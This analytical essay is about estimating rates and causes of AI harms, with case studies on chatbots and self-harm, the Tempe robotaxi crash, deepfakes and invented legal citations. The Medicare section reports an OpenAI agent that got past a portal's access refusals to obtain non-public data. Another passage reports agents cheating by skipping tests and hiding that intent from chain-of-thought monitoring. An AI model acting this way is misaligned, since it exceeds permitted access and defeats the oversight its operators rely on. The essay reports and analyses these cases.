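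A regulator does not need to wait for that analysis if the remaining risk is already too high. One entry per thousand closures might be a tenfold improvement and still be unacceptable where people are working on foot a few feet away. Judging whether the fix helped enough requires different evidence from judging whether it helped, and it also requires a decision about how much risk a road crew should bear.

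### Chatbots and self-harm

Chatbots have no equivalent of the miles used to measure robotaxi use, and outsiders have no register of harmful conversations. Mengesha and colleagues still tried to estimate a rate. Their SORT question was: each calendar year, in how many of the conversations where US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm does the chatbot encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them?

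Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure from public figures about ChatGPT. They combined its worldwide user numbers with estimates that 18% of its users were American and that it had between 60% and 75% of chatbot traffic. This gave 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the weekly totals by 0.15% and added up the results to estimate the number of relevant conversations in each year.

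The harm figures come from OpenAI's own assessments of how often its models gave an "undesired" response in difficult conversations about self-harm or suicide. The estimated share was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after a new model came out, and 8% from October after an update.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
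| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Undesired responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

By this estimate, chatbots became safer per relevant conversation, but the number of bad responses grew by two-thirds, or 1.6 million. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the systems were getting worse, while the rate alone might lead them to miss the increase. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern, in which exposure rises and harm per exposure falls, *Mitigating*. They would call it *Escalating* if harm per exposure were rising too. They warn that "Mitigating" can describe a harm that is large and growing.

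Mengesha and colleagues rated their confidence as medium. They treated each harm estimate as probably right to within a factor of two and each exposure estimate to within a factor of 1.5, then drew random values from those ranges many times. "Mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "Escalating" 9.8%, and "Unclassifiable" 31.6%. The 58.6% depends on the method and on the error sizes they guessed. It doesn't account for the possibility that OpenAI's percentages are badly wrong for other companies' chatbots.

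The random draws also treated the errors in harm and exposure as independent, even though the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad responses. If the researchers overestimated the number of users by half, both figures would be too high by half, and the rate would not change. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's percentages and on how much of the year's use came after each improvement.

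OpenAI measured those percentages on difficult conversations, so applying them to all relevant conversations may exaggerate the harm. The estimate also applies the 0.15% figure from late 2025 to two full years, treats one user in one week as one conversation, and assumes that people used the default model. Finally, it assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT and improved at the same time. That is especially doubtful for character platforms such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, tend to validate what users think instead of challenging it.

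The choice of timeframe matters as well. On the same assumptions, the weekly number of undesired responses at the start and end of the two years was:

January 2024: 34 million × 0.15% × 60% ≈ 31,000

December 2025: 243 million × 0.15% × 8% ≈ 29,000

Use had grown sevenfold, but the weekly number of bad responses was about the same. That number had been much higher in between. It would have been about 135,000 in July 2025, just before the first improvement, when there were perhaps 150 million US users. In an annual comparison, total harm grew from 2024 to 2025, even though it had fallen steeply by the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

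How steep the fall was depends on the other companies. If ChatGPT accounted for 60% of use in December 2025 and the other chatbots had not improved at all, the overall share of undesired responses would have been 29% (0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 60%). That would be about 106,000 a week, more than three times as many as in January 2024. Comparable figures from Google and Character.AI would do more to resolve this than additional news reports.

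As with robotaxis, a broader denominator makes the same harm look smaller. An undesired response in 8% of relevant conversations is about one in twelve. Across all weekly users, the vast majority of whom never mention suicide, it is about one in 8,300. The company can truthfully quote the lower rate, but the parent of a suicidal child needs to know the rate in relevant conversations.

The estimate counts undesired responses, which range from a missed chance to recommend help to active encouragement, so neither figure is a suicide rate. Some people who received such a response will have come to no harm, and other people may have come to harm after conversations that OpenAI would have rated as acceptable. Dividing the few cases in the incident databases by 4 million would not produce a meaningful death rate either, because nobody knows how many deaths went unrecorded.

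A suicide that follows a conversation with a chatbot also wasn't necessarily caused by it. People already at high risk of suicide are more likely to discuss it with a chatbot, so users who discuss it would die by suicide at a higher rate than other users even if chatbots had no effect. Estimating the effect would require a comparison with similar people who did not use a chatbot, or who used one with better safeguards. The estimate would also have to include people whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents, but they do not attempt this in their estimate.

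### Delusions during chatbot use

Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions appeared or worsened during long conversations with chatbots. A collection of such descriptions, called a *case series*, has no comparison group. It includes only people who saw a doctor who thought to ask about chatbots and then wrote up the case.

If the transcripts survive, a good case series can still show what the patient believed before the conversations started, whether the chatbot agreed with a false belief, and whether it added details of its own. A pattern across patients can suggest a mechanism, such as a chatbot that keeps endorsing whatever the user says. It can also suggest whom to study, such as people who had stopped sleeping or had a history of mania. Doctors learned of many drug side effects this way before anybody could estimate how common they were.

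Because so many people use chatbots, the fact that a psychotic episode followed chatbot use is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, whatever technology they use. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots had 243 million weekly US users in December 2025. At that rate, about 49,000 of those users would have a first episode each year. Many of them would have used a chatbot in the weeks before they became ill, even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis. Fifty published cases would be compatible with no effect, a small harmful effect or a large one.

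The illness can also lead to the chatbot use. Somebody in the early stages of an episode may sleep less, withdraw from friends and become preoccupied with an idea, all of which could lead to longer conversations with a chatbot. The conversations would then begin as a symptom, though they might still make the illness worse. Doctors looking at a drug's side effects often check whether the problem fades when the patient stops taking it and returns when they start again. The same check would help here, but patients who stop using a chatbot often begin treatment at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

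Among adults with no history of psychosis who talk to a chatbot for more than two hours a day, how many have a first psychotic episode each year? The answer to this SORT question would need to be compared with the same figure for otherwise similar adults who use chatbots less. A case series contains only part of the numerator for the first group and no data on the second.

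## What a single failure shows about people and institutions

Investigators can learn from a single failure why it happened, but not how often such failures happen. They reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the safeguards that should have interrupted it, and ask whether a different action at each point would have changed the outcome. They also look for evidence that only one of the competing explanations can account for.

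The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described two ways of using such evidence in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). In a *hoop test*, investigators look for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true, so its absence rules the explanation out. In a *smoking-gun test*, they look for evidence that would hardly ever exist if the explanation were false, so finding it nearly proves the explanation. In Bayesian terms, a smoking gun has a very high likelihood ratio. Investigators can often judge that ratio from what they know about brakes, computer logs and people, without counting similar events.

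### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

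Shortly after the crash, Tempe's police chief suggested that neither a human nor a machine could easily have avoided it, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. This explanation fails a hoop test for the machine. If darkness had hidden her from the car, its sensors should have detected her only at the last moment, but they detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car, at 43 mph, was more than 100 metres away. Even with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 55 metres.

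The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point, called *action suppression*, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. By the end of the pause, the car could no longer stop in time, and Uber had designed the car only to sound a warning and slow gradually in that situation. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the pause, simple physics suggests that it would still have hit her, but at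 about 15 mph.

Volvo's emergency braking could have intervened, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator, who told investigators she had been watching the self-driving system's display. Records from the streaming service Hulu showed her phone had been playing a television programme, which is hard to reconcile with her account. Video from inside the car showed her looking down repeatedly and looking up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

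Uber could have reviewed such videos to check on its operators, but rarely did. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. It had no safety division, and Arizona did not require companies to get a safety plan approved before testing on public roads.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired.

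### One programme or every programme

Some of these findings concern only Uber, while others apply to any company that tested cars in the same way.

| Weakness | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Software lost track of an object when its label changed | Uber's software at the time |
| One-second pause before braking, with Volvo's system disabled | Uber's design |
| One operator per car, and videos that managers rarely reviewed | Uber's test programme |
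| Dependence on a person to watch automation that seldom needs help | Any programme with such operators |
| No approval of safety plans | Every company testing in Arizona |
| Voluntary safety assessments for the federal regulator | Every company testing in the United States |

The findings about government apply generally because the same rules covered every company. Arizona's published rules required no approved safety plan, so one crash was enough to expose the gap without a sample of companies. The crash did not show that other companies were as careless as Uber, since a company can employ two operators and watch its videos even if no law requires it.

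The finding about operators is general for another reason. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare irregular jumps of its pointer, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Later research on aircraft cockpits found similar lapses among people supervising reliable automation. Psychologists understood this weakness before the death in Tempe, and their research is the reason to expect the same problem at other companies.

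The NTSB addressed only one of its six recommendations to Uber. In the other five, it asked the federal regulator, Arizona and an association of state motor vehicle agencies to check companies' plans for testing safely.

### Categories of harm

The Tempe crash belongs in two of the six categories that Hoffmann developed at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The software's misclassification of Herzberg was an AI failure, and the operator's inattention was a failure of human oversight. Hoffmann notes that such overlaps are common.

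In *harm by design*, the developer intends the harm, as with apps made to produce fake nude images. In *misuse*, only the user intends it, as when antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens so that Google's image search would return them for searches for "Jewish baby stroller".

Integration harm can occur without ill intent or a malfunction. In 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed its side streets to non-residents at rush hour because navigation apps were sending so many commuters through them. The apps had correctly found the fastest routes, and the harm came from thousands of drivers following them through a small town. A test of the apps' accuracy would have revealed no fault, and there was no inattentive operator to replace.

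Distinguishing integration harm from harm by design can require knowing what a company foresaw, and outsiders seldom know this. Hoffmann assumes harm was unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise, so the integration category probably includes some reckless decisions.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. Many of the incidents involve systems that do a single job, and regulations that apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power would not cover them. The Tempe crash supports this, since the software in the car that killed Herzberg could not tell a pedestrian from a bicycle. But Hoffmann relies on examples of harm by simple systems and does not compare harm per use, which matters because simple systems have been used for longer and in more places.

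### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026), it began with routine queries, and when the portal blocked access to certain information, it found a way around. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

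The refusals are important evidence about the cause, because the agent would have had no blocks to get around if the portal had left the files open. But the first public account was incomplete. Marles said that the agent's dealings with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal. Two months later, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gave a timeline, based on documents tabled in parliament, in which the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

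Most of the criticism concerned what happened after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but accepted that its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government had learned of it only in September. The timeline shows three delays, each with a different possible remedy.

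| Delay | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June, Australian time, until OpenAI had documented it by 12 August | Up to 54 | Closer monitoring of agents while they run |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 | A deadline for reporting |
| Until the prime minister's office and national cyber officials learned of it | 9 | A direct contact and clear rules for passing on warnings |

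A strict reporting deadline would not have shortened the first delay, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. OpenAI found this one only by reviewing billions of agent runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. It then waited about a month before reporting it. According to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

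The government was responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's security staff checked that inbox once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness it described.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had good procedures for malicious cyberattacks but none designed to recognise a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the breach was new in any important way, so they were slow to consider its wider implications. The review places the significance of the case "less in its immediate cyber impacts than in what it revealed" about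 the country's preparedness. Because a government reviewing itself has reasons to be lenient, its criticisms of its own procedures are more credible than any praise.

The breach also bears on Hoffmann's finding about capability. A weaker agent would probably have given up when the portal refused it, so the agent's skill was one cause of the breach. OpenAI was also running the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and the portal was an old system. *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (CNA, 2026) reported that the government ordered departments to review their outdated computer systems after the breach. One breach with minor effects can't overturn a finding about hundreds of incidents, and in Tempe a much cruder system did far more harm. But Hoffmann was writing in October 2025 about the systems people had used up to then, and it would be risky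 to assume that the finding will hold for agents that can get past a website's defences without anyone asking them to.

### The records an agent leaves

Outside investigators can examine a crashed car, but most of the evidence about an AI agent stays with its developer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators need. It adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to trace an accident from individual mistakes back to the organisation, and it sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

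*System factors* are present before anyone gives the agent a task. They include its training data and training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the *scaffolding*, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools. *Contextual factors* are specific to one occasion, such as an ambiguous request, excessive access or a web page containing malicious instructions. *Cognitive errors* are mistakes the agent makes in observing, interpreting, deciding or acting.

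The Medicare breach could have had causes in each group. Training might have rewarded the agent for finding an answer by any means, which would be a system factor. The task might have been impossible to complete with public data, which would be a contextual factor. The agent might also have mistaken the portal's refusal for a technical fault, or recognised it as a prohibition and carried on. Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which implies the latter, but either error could lead to the same breach.

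Investigators need three kinds of information to tell these apart. Activity logs record the agent's inputs, its actions and its *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. System documentation and access to the system let investigators check how the developer trained and configured the agent, and rerun the task with one thing changed. Details of the tools show what the agent could reach and what messages it received. For instance, if the scaffolding cut off an error message before the agent saw it, a log of the agent's decisions alone would make it look reckless.

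Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what an incident report should contain and what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it. Public databases usually leave out chains of thought and browsing histories, which can be sensitive. Yet in one OpenAI evaluation, an agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests.

Even full access may not produce an answer. Researchers have found that penalising a model for thinking about cheating can teach it to hide those thoughts and keep cheating, so an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence if the developer trained the model that way. Developers can also be unsure why their systems changed. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have combined to cause the problem.

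### Accidents as products of a system

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, makes the classic argument for looking beyond the last person to make a mistake. Perrow examined the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Blaming them would have overlooked the misleading instruments they relied on.

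Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents unavoidable in the long run. One is *interactive complexity*, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that there is so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if rare. Adding safeguards may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking partly because its own radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other, and it added the one-second pause to protect against false alarms.

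The engineer Nancy Leveson offers a more practical version in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which treats safety as a problem of control. Whoever controls a process needs the power to act on it, an accurate picture of its state, and feedback that keeps the picture accurate. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, which can occur even if every component works as specified. In Tempe, the software controlled the car, the operator supervised the software, managers supervised the operator, and the state was supposed to supervise the company. The managers had feedback from videos but seldom used it, and the state had hardly any.

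This makes a single case valuable even if its exact details never recur. Teaching the software to recognise a person pushing a bicycle would have prevented another crash like Herzberg's, but regular checks of the videos would have caught distracted operators whatever the software got wrong next. The argument doesn't need a failure rate either. A company that never looks at its videos has a serious weakness, and as a result it cannot know how often its operators look away.

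Other researchers dispute how much the type of system contributes to accidents. Todd La Porte and colleagues studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled, and found that they had remarkably few serious accidents. Perrow himself distinguished system accidents from the more common kind, which starts with an obvious component failure. Tempe arguably belongs to the common kind, because a driver watching her phone is an obvious failure.

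Investigators usually examine an organisation only after an accident. If they find ignored warnings and a weak safety culture, hindsight bias can make these look more decisive than they were. Companies that never had a fatal crash may have had the same faults. Had the NTSB inspected every company testing driverless cars in 2018, it might have found that most of them failed to review their videos. That failure could still have been one of the causes of the death, but it would not alone explain why Uber's car was the one that killed somebody.

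### Where the causal chain stops

Investigators can always trace a cause further back, and where they stop depends partly on their purpose. In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber over Herzberg's death. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB, whose job is to prevent future accidents, investigated the same events and directed most of its recommendations at governments. Someone interested in markets could go further back and ask whether competition to launch driverless cars had encouraged Uber to economise on operators.

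The evidence tends to weaken as attention moves from the car to the people and institutions around it. Volvo could simulate what its brakes would have done, and simple physics shows what earlier braking could have achieved. The effect of a second operator is harder to establish, though a colleague in the car would probably have discouraged the operator from watching television. The effect of state approval is even more speculative. Arizona might have insisted on a plan for keeping operators alert, but Uber could have submitted an excellent plan and then ignored it. All three reforms are reasonable to consider, though the NTSB's findings do not support them equally well.

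The same choice about where to stop looking for causes arises with the Medicare breach. OpenAI's critics can stop at the company's month of silence. A security engineer might go on to the outdated portal, and an auditor to the inbox that staff read once a day. These explanations are compatible, but each puts the burden of change on somebody different, so it matters who chose where to stop. Governments, for example, have an interest in stopping at the company.

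Investigators can use a single reconstructed case to decide what to measure, although they can't estimate a rate from it. After the Tempe crash, a regulator could have taken a random sample of videos from every company testing driverless cars and measured how often operators looked away for more than two seconds. After the Medicare breach, a regulator could have asked each AI developer how long it took to discover unauthorised access by its own agents.

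### The outages of November 2026

In other cases, nobody has established that AI helped cause the failure. In *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, Tangermann (2026) lists the failures of one month: a nationwide halt to flights, days without core Microsoft services, and disruption at Apple, United Airlines, several banks and the National Security Agency (NSA). Nissen (2026) pointed out in *Is it AI?* that, as of 17 November, the companies had released too little detail for consumers to know what had happened.

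Officials offered explanations anyway. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit*, quotes the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, as telling Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Mullin also told reporters he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack, and blamed new technology running on top of very old computer systems.

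A more specific account appeared the next day. AI tools had been finding security flaws faster than organisations could safely repair them, and some of the repairs had gone wrong. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini (*A failure of implementation*, 2026) that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same. Tangermann also gives this explanation, although the article's headline simply blames AI.

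For AI to have caused an outage in this way, an AI tool must have found the flaw, and the patch for that flaw must have brought the system down. The tool must also have made a difference, for example by creating such a backlog that staff skipped their usual tests. There is good evidence of a backlog. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. The evidence that patches caused the bank and NSA outages is second-hand but comes from people with access to those involved. None of these accounts traces a particular outage to a particular patch, and the statement from Warner's team did not cover the airlines.

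Faulty updates can also cause enormous outages when AI is not involved. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. An outage after a patch is therefore weak evidence that AI played a part. A bank's internal records could help settle the question if they showed who or what found the flaw, which tests staff skipped and why.

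Even if everyone agreed on the sequence of events, they could still disagree about what kind of failure it was. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, called the outages "a failure of implementation", because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect. That resembles a failure of human oversight. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that some disruption was unavoidable, like closing a bridge to repair a crack before it collapses. His account is closest to Hoffmann's category of integration harm, since it holds that the AI tools worked and found real flaws.

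The outages might not count as AI harm under Hoffmann's definition, which requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm. They could count under the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which Ezell and colleagues adopt, because it includes harm that AI leads to "directly or indirectly". The banks have less need to settle the question, because testing patches on a few machines first and keeping a way to reverse them would help whether a person or an AI found the flaw.

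## Whether early failures predict later ones

A failure that has happened once is a forecast only if its cause is likely to outlast it. The outlook is worst when later systems keep the fault, people use those systems more or trust them with more, and nobody corrects the fault quickly. These factors set a harm's *trajectory*, the direction in which exposure, harm per exposure and severity move over time. Leaving severity aside:

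later harms = earlier harms × growth in exposure × change in harm per exposure

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots' responses about self-harm became safer between 2024 and 2025, but that growth in use outweighed the improvement. Someone who had seen the failures of 2024 and predicted more of them would have been right.

Slow correction matters because use keeps growing until the fault is fixed. If use doubles every six months, exposure to the fault will be about 12% higher after one month and sixteen times as high after two years. The same fault can also become more severe. An agent that ignores refusals can do limited damage if it can only read web pages, but far more if it can move money.

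### Precursors at nuclear plants

A *precursor* is a failure that shares part of its causal path with a worse one. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, nearly the same sequence of events partly melted the core at Three Mile Island.

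The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has looked for such events systematically since 1979, through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Analysts take an event that did no harm and ask how likely it was to end in core damage. They treat the equipment that failed as failed, give everything else its usual chance of failing, and add up the remaining routes to an accident:

P(core damage | event) = sum over remaining routes of P(every safeguard on that route fails | event)

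Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is broken. If the other generator has a 2% chance of failing, and the crew would then have a 5% chance of failing to restore power in time, the probability of core damage by this route is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. The programme counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. If a fault went undiscovered for months, analysts calculate the probability of core damage over that period with the fault and subtract the probability without it.

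The same reasoning applies to a robotaxi entering a closed freeway lane. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker is in the car's path in 10% of entries, the car fails to stop for that worker 5% of the time, and the worker fails to get out of the way half the time. Each entry then has a one-in-400 chance of hitting the worker. Over Waymo's thirteen spring entries, the chance of at least one such collision would have been about 3%, so the lack of injuries is very weak evidence that the entries were safe.

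Real numbers are hard to find. Engineers have long records of how often generators and valves fail, but Waymo has published nothing comparable about how its cars behave inside a closure. The safeguards may also share a weakness. Software that misses a row of cones may be worse than usual at recognising a worker crouching behind a machine, in which case 5% is too low. Precursor analysis can allow for such dependence only if analysts know about it.

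### The disputed accident ratio

A much simpler way to forecast serious accidents is to count trivial ones. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, wrote that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. In 1969 Frank Bird published a different ratio of one serious injury to ten minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. If either ratio were fixed, preventing trivial accidents would prevent a predictable number of serious ones.

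Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether minor accidents predict major ones. Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original records have not survived. Minor and major accidents also often have different causes. Injury rates at BP's American refineries were improving before 2005, when a tower at the Texas City refinery overfilled, leading to an explosion that killed 15 workers. Measures that prevent slips and falls do not prevent overfilling. A review panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken its record on personal injuries for evidence that its chemical processes were safe.

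Heinrich was describing accidents of a similar kind, and his idea is more defensible when limited to them. Small failures help predict a large one if they lie on the same causal path and the chance that a small failure leads to a large one stays roughly constant. That chance can change suddenly. If a company moves its robotaxis from city streets to freeways, the software may misread cones as often as before, but more of the mistakes will cause serious injury. A chatbot's wrong dates and misquoted poems don't help forecast suicides, because they aren't on the same causal path.

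### Robotaxis and deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues compared how two kinds of AI harm developed over about a decade. They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemiologists, who have to advise governments during an outbreak even when case counts are incomplete.

| Phase | What is happening |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody could detect one |
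| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and very infrequent for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents settle at a persistently high rate |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

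A harm can also move backwards, for instance when a safeguard stops working.

The AI Incident Database contained 75 incidents involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems from July 2014 to February 2025. Reports rose after a Tesla driver's death in 2016, the Uber crash in Tempe in 2018 and the Cruise accident in 2023, then returned to their baseline each time. After the deaths in 2016 and 2018, the return took six to twelve months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the pattern to companies' quick reactions, such as Uber suspending testing within days of the crash.

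But the spikes were small. The database had no incidents in 73 of the 128 months, so two or three extra news stories could look like a crisis. Its monthly counts also bore little relation to the collisions that companies reported to California's regulator. The history is therefore better evidence of how attention to robotaxis rose and fell than of how dangerous they were. For the four years with mileage data, the database had 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles. The rate per mile seemed to fall, but the decline was not statistically significant.

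Deepfakes followed a different course. The researchers analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so they used the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools as a proxy for exposure. They halved each star's weight every 24 months because tools go out of date. They used Google searches for "deepfake" as a proxy for media attention. They then estimated how many incidents to expect each month and looked for lasting changes in the number above that estimate.

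They found a change in March 2022, when the excess moved to a higher level after 60 quiet months and stayed there for the remaining 43. The database averaged 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month before the change and 6.5 afterwards.

The broad increase is clear, but its date and cause are uncertain. Abraham and colleagues link the change to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. Both came out in 2023, so they fit that year's surge in the raw count but cannot explain a change in March 2022. Other reasonable settings for the same analysis put the change anywhere from September 2021 to January 2023. Dividing the data more finely also brings the excess back to about its historical average in the last eight months, even though those months had the most incidents, 13.2 a month. Deepfake tools may have become less harmful per use, or GitHub stars, which show only that somebody bookmarked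 the code, may have grown faster than actual use.

The phase rules would have classed the 43 months as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers chose the label "unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to lower the risk structurally.

### Which interventions worked

Abraham and colleagues also compared incident levels before and after 22 events in deepfake policy. They conclude that early action by platforms worked and that broad frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act and the international Bletchley Declaration, did not. Their main evidence that platform action worked is a large, statistically significant drop after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. But the test compared only the three months before the change with the three months after, when the database was recording about one deepfake incident every three or four months, so a single story more or less could have produced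 the result. The same method also found an equally large, significant rise after Facebook launched a competition to improve deepfake detection, so crediting TikTok's policy with the drop requires a reason not to blame the competition for the rise.

For self-driving cars, none of the 17 crashes, regulations and company decisions that they tested had a statistically significant effect.

Their explanation for the contrast between the two histories is more convincing than these tests. A few companies run identifiable robotaxi fleets under government permits, so regulators know which company to contact. When Cruise stopped operating, its reported collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. By contrast, people have copied the code of deepfake tools thousands of times, and no one can withdraw all the copies. An early failure is therefore more likely to signal later ones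 if nobody can shut the system down.

Central control makes fast correction possible but does not guarantee it. Waymo controls all its cars, yet twice in 2026 it sent them back to freeways before they had stopped entering construction zones.

### False citations in court

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they submitted six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The case became famous among lawyers, who could avoid the same mistake by looking up each citation before filing it. If publicity and an easy remedy were enough, the problem should have become less common.

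Court cases involving material invented by AI have become more common. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions from around the world in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It had more than 500 cases by November 2025, and 35 more were added in a single week in the first half of 2026, a pace of about 1,800 a year.

The count leaves out any false citation that neither the judge nor the opposing side noticed, and any that the judge chose not to mention. It probably also exaggerates the growth. Few judges knew to look for invented cases before *Mata*, and many now do, so a false citation is more likely to be mentioned in a decision. Nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI, so the rate per AI-drafted filing could have fallen while the total rose.

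*Mata* was still an accurate sign of further cases. The mechanism persisted in later products, including ones built for lawyers. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found in 2024 that legal research tools from two leading publishers gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. These errors included citing real cases that did not support the point, as well as inventing cases. Use also spread, notably to people representing themselves, who may never have heard of the earlier fines.

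Correction was slow because the last safeguard is a person checking the citation, and each lawyer or litigant has to learn to do that separately. The contrast between robotaxis and deepfakes does not capture this reason. Control over the technology is fairly central, since a handful of companies supply most of the chatbots.

### From test prompts to billions of conversations

Developers want to forecast failures before anyone is harmed, but they can test far fewer prompts than users will send. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss the problem, while ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred that trigger it.

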